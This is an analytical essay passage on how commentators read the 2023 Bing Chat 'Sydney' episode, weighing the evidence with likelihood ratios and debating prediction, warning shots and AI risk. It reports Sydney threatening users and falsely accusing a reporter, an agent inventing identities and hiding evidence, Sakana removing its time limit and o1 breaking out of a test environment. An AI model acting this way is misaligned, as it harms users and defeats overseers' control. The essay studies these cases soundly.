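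Russell asked for licences for AI providers, a new regulatory agency, and a duty to build in a working off switch. He also wanted the government to force systems off the market if they copied themselves, broke into other computers or defamed real people. Little of this depended on Sydney, and he took the off-switch requirement from guidelines written in 2018. Under his own rules, the stronger case against Bing Chat would have been its claim to have evidence linking an AP reporter to a murder. He did not mention that claim, although he listed several people whom ChatGPT had falsely accused. He drew on the testimony again that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, for a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios".

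### Evidence about the companies

A second group thought the episode showed more about Microsoft and OpenAI than about machines. Some of them were as worried about AI as Leahy was.

People often cite Evan Hubinger's collection of screenshots, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, as a catalogue of dangerous machine behaviour, a reading the title encourages. But he meant misaligned in behaviour, not in goals, and he was mainly "honestly surprised at how bad the fine-tuning" appeared to be. His surprise matters because he was a specialist who had evidently expected better of the two companies, although he worked for one of their competitors.

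The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours drew the narrowest conclusion in this group, that we had learned "a little" from Bing about how careful large companies would be. Its post compared the launch with that of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a 2014 video game famous for its bugs. The post's author, who disclosed that his brother used to work for OpenAI, had been writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe and could easily have cited Sydney as support, but he guessed that companies would take more care as their systems became more dangerous. If he was right, a company's carelessness with a chatbot that could only be rude is weak evidence of how it would handle a lethal system.

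Karnofsky made the opposite guess. He feared that under the same market pressures companies might rush far more powerful systems to customers "in a mad dash to capture market share". The disagreement is largely about whether a company can tell when its system has become dangerous. A company that knows its system is lethal has strong reasons to hold it back, but Karnofsky thought companies usually have no idea what they have built, so those reasons wouldn't apply. 80,000 Hours thought it unlikely that anyone would build a catastrophically dangerous system by accident, but called the possibility worth taking seriously.

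Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, made a related point in a joke that *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* reprints. He recalled people assuring him that sensible developers would never connect an AI to the internet once it showed signs of agency or of seeing humans as threats. He gave reality's answer as "lol this would make a great search engine". The joke was a fair criticism of that reassurance, but the reassurance may have been partly right. Bing Chat could only read the web, and the post mentions hearsay that it might have been reading Bing's stored copy.

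None of these writers knew much about what had happened inside Microsoft. Later reports of OpenAI's warning and of the unapproved test in India made this reading considerably stronger than it was in February. The red team's narrow aim weakens it a little, because a company can test in good faith and still look for the wrong thing.

### A faulty product and its audience

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor already wrote a newsletter criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In response to Sydney, they published *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why* (2023), which called anthropomorphizing AI "dangerous" and blamed companies and journalists for it. They argued that users who imagine a mind behind the text will find a misbehaving chatbot more disturbing and may be more likely to act on a harmful suggestion. They also feared that ideas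 such as "robot rights" would distract from urgent policy questions.

Others made similar complaints that month. According to VentureBeat, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell responded to a Washington Post article, in which the chatbot claimed to feel and think, with "Journalists: please stop anthropomorphizing these systems!" The VentureBeat reporter replied that this was difficult when the tool had a name, used emojis and called itself "I". Benj Edwards, a technology journalist quoted in Willison (2023), thought it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had feelings. But he anthropomorphized it himself by calling it a "superhuman liar", since lying requires knowing that what you say is false. A philosophy professor writing in Fortune (2023) called machine sentience "a red herring" and thought the pressing question was why people imagine it so easily.

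On this point the alarmed camp mostly agreed with them. Zvi told readers to stop mistaking current language models for conscious beings. Russell complained in a footnote that films make consciousness seem the main danger, when the real problem is competence. A chess program, for example, can beat a person without having feelings.

These critics also faulted Microsoft. Narayanan told AP that it was "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails" after OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT. This probably gets the history wrong, because if Gwern was right, Microsoft had never received those guardrails. Narayanan also called it disingenuous of Microsoft to treat the failures as a matter of tone. That criticism holds up well, since a false accusation of murder isn't a problem of tone.

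Gary Marcus also thought his older advice had held up. In *Why is Bing so reckless?*, Marcus (2023) repeated six questions that he and Ernest Davis had published in 2019 for readers to ask about any new AI system, and wrote that "every word still applies". He then added a seventh question, more relevant to Sydney than the original six, about whether the system's guardrails were adequate and whether anyone had investigated them thoroughly.

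Marcus also used the episode to criticise the press. Roose had praised the new Bing in the New York Times a week before his famous conversation with it. Marcus complained that the paper had announced a revolution without testing the product hard enough or consulting sceptics. Roose then wrote that he had changed his mind, the best-known reversal of the episode. In *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing*, Marcus compared Bing with Tay and with Galactica, a science chatbot from Meta that had lasted three days. He wondered, in a joke about the British prime minister Liz Truss, whether Bing would outlast a lettuce, which it easily did.

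Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, focused on the chatbot's factual errors rather than how it treated users. According to Zvi, Diakopoulos asked Bing Chat about recent news, found inaccuracies in 7 of its 15 answers, and suggested that Microsoft step back from the experiment. Such errors may well have mattered more to ordinary users than the threats did, though screenshots of the threats were much more striking.

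This camp explains people's fear of the text better than it explains the text's hostility. ChatGPT also called itself "I" but rarely threatened anyone. The writer Dan Sinker, whom Willison quoted on 20 February, explained the hostility by comparing a long conversation with Bing to a hall of mirrors, in which "ultimately, you are talking to yourself". That fits the users who asked for a dark side, but not the man who wanted to see *Avatar*, because Sydney was ruder than he was.

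The argument about language has continued without reference to Bing. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) object even to saying that chatbots can learn, think or decide. They argue that such language helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation. This objection goes much further than asking journalists not to believe a chatbot's declaration of love. It would also make it awkward to describe the AISI incident of 2026, in which an agent invented identities to get its code accepted, because readers need a verb for what the agent did.

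### Teething trouble

Microsoft's executives, including Mehdi and Parakhin, treated the hostility as a rare fault of the kind a limited release is meant to find. They had more to gain from their interpretation than any other camp had from its own. If Parakhin's surprise was sincere, they had also known the least about the problem in advance.

Investors appear to have taken a similar view. By Zvi's figures, Microsoft's shares fell from a high of $272 on 14 February to $258 on the 17th, but were still up 11% for the month, compared with 5% for the American market. Google's shares had lost about 10% over a factual error in a demonstration of its chatbot. Share prices move for many reasons, but Microsoft's gave little encouragement to anyone who, like Zvi, hoped investors would punish a careless release.

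If the episode was only teething trouble, ordinary repairs should have fixed it, and in everyday conversations they largely did. That view fits less well with the return of the threats in Copilot a year later, and it leaves out Deepa Gupta's complaint and OpenAI's reported warning.

### The users who missed Sydney

Many users were angry after Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Some were upset to lose an entertaining product or a useful research tool. Others felt that Microsoft had harmed Sydney, and Ars Technica called the new limits a "lobotomy".

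The word is misleading because the Bring Sydney Back website later showed that the character was still there. It is also unclear who the victim would have been, since Sydney had kept no memory from one session to the next.

Zvi rejected the suggestion that users who provoked the chatbot were torturing it in public. But he agreed with the software developer Perry Metzger that it "feels pretty sociopathic" to torment something for fun when it behaves much like a distressed person. This claim is about the tormentor's character and doesn't require Sydney to feel anything. The novelist David Brin drew the opposite lesson, that human empathy for AI was the danger.

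Zvi's roundup also includes a post by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom he suspected of joking. Zvi listed the post as a case of anthropomorphism and answered that language models don't do things like "noticing" or "trying to slip the leash". He allowed that a model might behave strangely if its developers told it to ignore facts reflected in its training data.

One person in the roundup, who had never used Bing Chat, had become reluctant to criticise the chatbot in public, or even to call it Sydney, for fear of angering it or some future AI. "Rationally and morally, I disagree with my own actions," the person wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this as an example of the harm that anthropomorphism does, while Leahy could cite it as evidence that a chatbot can influence people even if all it can do is write.

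### Errors in the retelling

Some early accounts of the episode were wrong. Zvi reports that Bloomberg said Sydney revealed a shadow self called Venom to Roose, but Venom came from the Stratechery conversation. Each user had asked for a dark character and received a different one. Combining the two conversations makes it look as if Sydney had one fixed secret identity that it revealed to several people.

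Later summaries tend to leave out what the users typed. vale.rocks' *Bing Sydney* (2025), a personal blog post, calls the chatbot "frankly completely evil" and claims that it acted "without explicit provocation". The claim about provocation is roughly fair to the *Avatar* argument, but wrong about Venom and about Roose's list of destructive acts, both of which users had asked for. The post also says the whole project took about three months but adds that it may have taken longer, and the earlier tests in India show that it did.

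The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that reprints Time's article, uses more careful wording. Its title for the incident, "Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users", describes the text on the screen without attributing an intention to the chatbot. Similar wording would have suited most of the February headlines.

### Testing before release

The camps disagreed about what Sydney was, but most thought Microsoft should have tested it better. Marcus wanted thoroughly investigated guardrails. 80,000 Hours called the launch a good example of a large company failing to test a product adequately. Zvi accepted that no hired team could match the whole internet at provoking a chatbot, but thought Microsoft could have done far better.

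At the Senate hearing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, including tests by outsiders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked for licences and independent audits. Russell, who said the United States had more rules for sandwiches than for AI, also supported third-party testing. He wanted AI companies to prove their products safe before selling them, as makers of medicines and aeroplanes must.

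But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei also warned that it was not yet easy to find all of a system's bad behaviours without "first broadly deploying it to users, which is what creates the risk". This is very close to the defence Kevin Scott had offered Roose, and it came from a competitor asking for regulation. Microsoft had tested Bing Chat, mostly against malicious users, and much of that work would have satisfied a law that required testing in general. To catch Sydney, the law would have had to require testers to act as ordinary customers who kept disagreeing with the chatbot.

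## How much should the episode change anyone's view of the earlier warnings?

Most people who argued about Sydney kept the opinions they started with. This may have been stubbornness, but it is also the right response to weak evidence. People can use probability theory to tell the two apart if they put rough numbers on what they expected.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation was equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind about the hypothesis, however dramatic it was.

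The likelihood ratio applies to odds, so a belief of 20% first becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability. All the probabilities below are illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

A reader might start with a 20% belief that today's training methods produce AIs that seek power, then learn that a widely used chatbot has threatened its users and written about wanting to be free. If the belief is true, the probability of seeing this behavior might be 0.5, because some power-seeking systems would show it and others would hide it. If the belief is false, the probability might be 0.4, because a model that imitates human writing might produce such lines anyway. With these numbers, the ratio is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.3125 and the belief from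 20% to about 24%.

Another hypothesis is that companies in a race release systems they were warned about. Microsoft, competing with Google, released Bing Chat against OpenAI's reported advice. We might put the probability of such a release at 0.3 if the hypothesis is true, since even reckless companies heed many warnings, and at 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is 6, which moves a 50% belief to about 86%. The release is less probable under this hypothesis than the threats were under the first one (0.3 against 0.5), but it is much stronger evidence because it would be so surprising if the hypothesis were false.

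Anyone can dispute these inputs, and the answer then changes a good deal.

| Hypothesis and starting belief | What the reader thinks | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training yields power-seeking AIs, 20% | As above | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 24% |
| | Such an AI would usually hide it | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 16% |
| | A chatbot with no such aims would rarely threaten anyone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 56% |
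| Racing companies ignore warnings, 50% | As above | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| | Software companies often do this without a race | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| | OpenAI's warning may not have happened | 0.37 | 0.145 | 2.6 | 72% |

The last row allows a 10% chance that the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources would have described such a warning even if OpenAI never gave one. The evidence in that row is therefore the newspaper report, which has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 if it is false.

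The reader who ends at 56% must assume that a chatbot would rarely threaten anyone unless it wanted something, which is hard to defend given the evidence that models play characters. The reader who ends at 60% has a better case, because Microsoft released Tay with no rival close behind. So 86% is probably too high, but under most reasonable inputs the race hypothesis still gains more than the power-seeking one.

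People who agree about everything Sydney wrote and why can still disagree about the earlier warnings because they started with different beliefs. With a likelihood ratio of 1.25, someone at 2% moves to about 2.5% and someone at 80% moves to about 83%, so they remain almost as far apart as before. Different starting beliefs probably explain more of the quarrel between the camps than disagreement about the transcripts does.

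Choosing the probabilities after the event also causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the problem of old evidence. Once you know that something happened, its probability for you is 1, so strictly speaking it can no longer support any theory. The philosopher Colin Howson proposed using the probabilities you would have had if you hadn't known about it. Anyone estimating those today has to imagine never having heard of Sydney, and can easily choose expectations that favor their own theory.

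### Ten launches and one scandal

People discuss Bing Chat because it went wrong in a memorable way, not because they had chosen it in advance as a test case. Ignoring this when weighing the episode will overstate the evidence.

Suppose companies launch ten chatbots, each with an independent 10% chance of a memorable failure. The chance of at least one such failure is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though nine launches in ten go smoothly on average. Someone who hears only about the failures will probably hear about at least one and may conclude that chatbots are generally out of control.

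Bing Chat's failure loses most of its weight as evidence once we count the launches that nobody wrote about. Suppose a pessimist thinks each launch has a 10% chance of failing, and an optimist thinks it is 5%. If they had agreed beforehand to watch only Bing Chat, its failure would have favoured the pessimist's estimate by a ratio of 2. Learning only that at least one launch in ten failed favours it by about 1.6 (65% against 40%), and learning that exactly one in ten failed favours it by about 1.2 (39% against 32%).

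Selection affects the race hypothesis too. Reporters asked what OpenAI had told Microsoft because Bing Chat had become famous for behaving badly. When a company ignores a supplier's warning and nothing happens, newspapers seldom report it. Ignored warnings may therefore be much more common than the 0.05 figure implies, both in industries where companies are racing and in those where they aren't.

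### Polite chatbots count as well

If a hostile chatbot is evidence for a theory, a well-behaved one must be evidence against it. In the first example, hostility had a probability of 0.5 if the power-seeking hypothesis was true and 0.4 if it was false. The probability of no hostility is then 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, a ratio of about 0.83, which lowers a 20% belief to about 17%.

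Someone who moved from 20% to 24% because of Sydney should therefore have been prepared to move to 17% if Bing Chat had been pleasant to everyone. Before the launch, this person should have put the probability of hostility at 42%. The average of 24% and 17%, weighted by how likely each outcome was, is the 20% they started with, since nobody can reasonably expect an experiment to raise their confidence whatever the result.

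A power-seeking AI might also be polite, to avoid suspicion. But the probabilities of politeness and hostility under the theory have to add up to 1, so a reader who gives politeness a probability of 0.7 has only 0.3 left for hostility. In that case, Sydney's hostility lowers their belief in the theory from 20% to 16%.

### Why an early warning might deserve extra credit

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when someone thought of the theory. A warning from 2021 and an explanation from March 2023 count equally if they give the same probability to a hostile chatbot. Most people feel that the earlier one deserves more credit, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it does. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory can't correctly predict something surprising by luck. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impressed the ignorant, but that it was strange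 for scientists to make much of them.

The philosopher Patrick Maher, who defends giving extra weight to successful predictions, offers a well-known thought experiment. One person watches a coin land 99 times, recites the results, and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before any flips, also ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people now have the same theory and the same evidence for it, but nearly everyone would rather bet with the second. That person is extremely unlikely to have gotten 99 flips right by luck and so almost certainly has a reliable method, while the first only needed to watch. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) lists Leibniz and Huygens among the earlier supporters of prediction.

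On this view, a successful warning is a reason to trust the method behind it, and the reason is stronger if the warning would have been hard to get right without a method. Predicting that some chatbot would embarrass its maker took hardly any method. Kenton and his colleagues' list of manipulative tactics was much more specific, so it gives more reason to trust the thinking that produced it. But it is only one success, and many other people published warnings before 2023, some in long lists. With so many guesses in print, a few would have matched Sydney fairly well even if nobody had a sound method.

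Theories designed after the event risk the statistical problem of overfitting, which Hitchcock and Sober discuss in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A theory with enough adjustable parts can match every accidental detail in the data and then fail on new data. A goal invented to cover everything Bing Chat claimed to want would fit the famous conversations but would not help predict the next one. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting a theory to known facts is a faulty method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

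John Maynard Keynes went further in 1921 and called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger. In his view, a guess is no better supported because it was made before the data came in. If Keynes was right, we should examine the reasoning in the old warnings directly, and Omohundro's argument about the chess robot is as good or as bad as it was in 2008.

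Howson gave a simple case where it is fine to fit a theory to the data. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as the share drawn. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. Similarly, a count of hostile replies in a random sample of Microsoft's logs would have been more useful than most of the predictions, even though nobody would have made it in advance.

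Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, even argues that a theory devised after the data has one advantage over a theory that predicted them. Someone who has already published a theory has a motive to tamper with new data so that they fit it. Nobody can have tampered with data for the sake of a theory that didn't exist yet. Dellsén is writing about scientific fraud, which there is no need to suspect here, but someone who has published a warning similarly has some reason to share the screenshots that fit it and to crop out what the user typed.

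Dellsén also explains that dates matter less than they seem to, because credit depends on whether the theorist designed the theory to fit the fact. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein published general relativity, but philosophers often say the theory predicted it, because Einstein seemingly did not use the oddity in building the theory. The main idea of the role-play account of Sydney is older than the chatbot, so the account deserves part of the credit that a prediction would get. An account whose author had been reading the transcripts for two weeks is much harder to judge, since outsiders can't check how much the author relied on them.

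### Alien drives or human ones

In 2025 the question of what counts as evidence became a public dispute, and Sydney was a minor part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that training produces AIs with strange drives that lead to helpful behaviour only under ordinary conditions. They compare training to evolution, as Hubinger and his co-authors did in 2019. They look for the difference between a kind AI and a strange one in unusual situations, because both would be polite in ordinary conversation.

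Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by newer models, including the blackmail experiments and Grok's praise of Hitler, and write that these look "just like" what the theory of alien drives predicts. Bing Chat isn't one of the six, but they cite it further down as an example of how inhuman AI psychology is, with notes on its declaration of love to Roose, the *Avatar* argument and Seth Lazar's recording.

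Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered that every item on the list of six is distinctly human; Hitler, for example, was a person. They added that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic. The three were not neutral either, since they founded an AI company, Mechanize, and their essay opens with critics' claim that their work will destroy the world.

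The critics' point applies even better to Sydney than to the six cases, because jealousy, sulking and wounded pride are very human faults. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. fairly replied that almost no ordinary person would respond to Grok's instructions by playing "MechaHitler". An AI may show human behaviour in circumstances that wouldn't produce it in a human. Similarly, few people would do what Sydney did when it interrupted a declaration of love to give sensible advice about rakes, then resumed the declaration.

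The word "alien" may not matter much. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the word a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons. S.K. likewise thought that if AIs had human drives, making them safe might be no easier than it would have been to keep the Germans from supporting the Nazis.

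### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

The more serious complaint from Barnett and his co-authors was that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". The philosopher Karl Popper made the same objection to Freud and to Marx's theory of history, arguing that their followers could explain anything that happened and so never risked being wrong. Barnett and his co-authors argue that if training produced alien drives, we would expect to catch AIs plotting against people, and that we rarely if ever do. S.K. replied that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

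That reply defends the theory but weakens the evidence for it. If weak models have no reason to reveal their drives, then the theory doesn't predict their misbehaviour, and much of Yudkowsky and Soares's list no longer supports it. They also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence. That warning must apply to bad behaviour as well as good.

They also call language models "noisy" evidence, because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. People share food for many possible reasons, but most of us still wouldn't suspect poison without a specific reason. The comparison is a little unfair, since we know a lot about co-workers from other people, and nobody trained the co-worker for months to seem generous.

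Some numbers, again invented, help to show what each side gets right. Suppose that a chatbot with strange drives misbehaves in 1% of conversations and a truly friendly one in 0.1%. A single polite conversation is then almost worthless as evidence (0.99 against 0.999), while a single hostile one has a likelihood ratio of 10. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give more weight to bad behaviour without being inconsistent. But a thousand polite conversations, if they were independent, would favour the friendly chatbot by about 8,500 to 1. One hostile conversation would do little to change that, so the rate of misbehaviour matters more than any single case.

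Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that both kinds of chatbot are equally polite in ordinary conversations. If so, the thousand conversations aren't evidence for either kind, and the argument depends on unusual situations. It would help if they said which unusual situations a model would have to handle well, and how often, for them to lower their estimate of the danger.

Another Forum reader objected that arguments about future AI have to be logical rather than empirical, since the behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable. A sound argument doesn't need a demonstration, but the argument behind the earlier warnings has factual premises, and researchers can test some of them on existing models. One is that training for friendliness leaves other drives in place. Bing Chat is a poor test of that premise, because Microsoft may have given it very little training for friendliness.

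The two sides also disagree about whether developers can keep fixing AI as problems appear. Barnett and his colleagues think developers make AI safer the way engineers made aeroplanes safer, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong, and they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only until an AI is strong enough to resist correction, after which people get one try. Barnett's side doubts that the change is so sharp. Their example of something between powerless and all-powerful is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. Sydney's repair fits both views, because everyone agrees that Bing Chat was too weak to resist correction.

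### Is there such a thing as a warning shot?

Connor Leahy called Sydney a warning shot, which made it sound like an observed event. Gwern argued in 2024 that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw, not something they observe. By definition nothing terrible happens in one, or people would call it a disaster. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire a warning shot and then kill the driver because the car doesn't stop, the news reports a shooting. Someone can therefore respond to any warning shot by saying that nothing bad happened and the danger was exaggerated.

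Gwern thinks this makes the common demand for a warning shot circular, because people who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot will only count an event as one if it worries them. A weak system's attempt at manipulation will look clumsy or even endearing, like a small child's threat to kill someone. We laugh at the child because children reliably grow up into ordinary adults, but Gwern sees no such assurance about AI. The company patches the fault, people make jokes and songs about it, and the next case no longer surprises anyone. He compares this to industrial accidents, where investigators usually find a long series of small failures that staff had learned to ignore because none had done any harm.

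Scott Alexander described a similar process that year in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. Around 2010, he recalled, it seemed easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users, do things its makers didn't want, edit its own code to gain power, or break out of its test environment. By 2024 there were examples of each, and none felt frightening.

Alexander's examples show why. Sakana, an automated scientist, removed the time limit its makers had set. But it contained a coding tool that shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, and the error was that time had run out. An OpenAI model, o1, got out of its test environment to reach a protected file. But OpenAI had told it to hack its way to that file, and had set up the test so badly that the intended route didn't work and another was left open. Bing Chat's attempt to break up Roose's marriage seemed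 to him "more like buggy code" than a revolt.

He compared this to the tests people once proposed for intelligence, such as winning at chess or passing for human in conversation. Each test lost its importance when a machine passed it, and he thought this was partly reasonable, because passing took less intelligence than people had expected. He could imagine a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and treats it as a routine security problem, and he admitted that he couldn't call this attitude wrong.

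That admission points to a gap in Gwern's argument. Sometimes people dismiss an alarming event because they have learned how it happened, and the explanation does make it less alarming, as in the Sakana case. Accident investigations are also selective, like news about chatbots. Investigators write long reports on the plant that exploded, but not on the many plants where staff ignored similar faults for decades without an accident.

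People can also learn from a harmless failure. The layman who brought their forecast forward after trying Bing Chat did learn something, rightly or not. In principle, it is easy to break the circle by writing down beforehand which event would change your mind and by how much. For example, someone could write that an AI hiding evidence from its operators outside any test would double their estimate of the danger. They might still be tempted to explain the event away afterwards, but others could hold them to what they wrote.

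Gwern mentions the Cold War. People cite its many nuclear near misses both as proof of danger and as proof that the system was safe, and each side is partly right. If there had been ten near misses, each with an even chance of leading to war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been about one in a thousand. So survival is evidence that a typical near miss had a less than even chance of leading to war. But the near misses also showed that things went wrong more often than anyone had thought.

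Bing Chat's failure is a reason to raise estimates of how often companies release AI systems that behave badly. It did little damage because the chatbot had no means of carrying out its threats, not because a safeguard stopped it at the last moment. The lack of damage therefore doesn't show that a more capable system would also have been harmless.

### What citing Sydney does to a warner's credibility

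People who pointed to Sydney in February 2023 were also risking their own reputations. Microsoft mostly suppressed the behaviour within two weeks, and how that affected the credibility of anyone who had given a warning should depend on what they had claimed.

An audience might give a warner an even chance of being a good guide to AI. Suppose the warner says that no ordinary repair will stop the chatbot's threats, and that a quick repair has a probability of 0.2 if the warner is a good guide and 0.8 if not. When Microsoft's limits work, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the audience's trust falls from 50% to 20%. If the warner had instead said that Microsoft would probably fix the chatbot soon, and that more capable systems were the real worry, the repair would not have lowered the audience's trust. Karnofsky took roughly this position. It was safer, but he gained little credit from the repair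 because nearly everybody expected one.

The post that called Bing Chat "the AI fire alarm" was closer to the riskier kind of claim, and its author's forecast for the following year failed. Audiences tend to judge people who warn about AI as a group, so one person's panic may damage a careful researcher's credibility. Careful researchers therefore have reason to object publicly when an ally overstates the case, as Zvi did when he endorsed the argument that Sydney's threats were probably not misalignment.

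People who issue warnings can also lose credibility by claiming too much foresight. *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophers' debate about prediction, discusses a scientist who pretends to have more support for her theory than she does. People's disapproval of her suggests that they give extra credit for real predictions. Someone who wrote in 2014 that weak AIs would behave well, then claimed in 2023 to have expected Sydney all along, would invite the same disapproval. Hubinger, by contrast, admitted his surprise, which made his collection of screenshots easier to trust.

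Those who dismissed Sydney can be judged by later events too. People who said only that Bing Chat's fault was minor and that Microsoft would fix it were mostly right, but those who said that chatbots would never do anything worse than talk have since had to account for the agent in the British tests that invented identities and hid evidence of its actions. Barnett and his colleagues made the more careful claim that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks. New incidents can add to that list, so they too could say in advance which incident would make them take the larger danger seriously.
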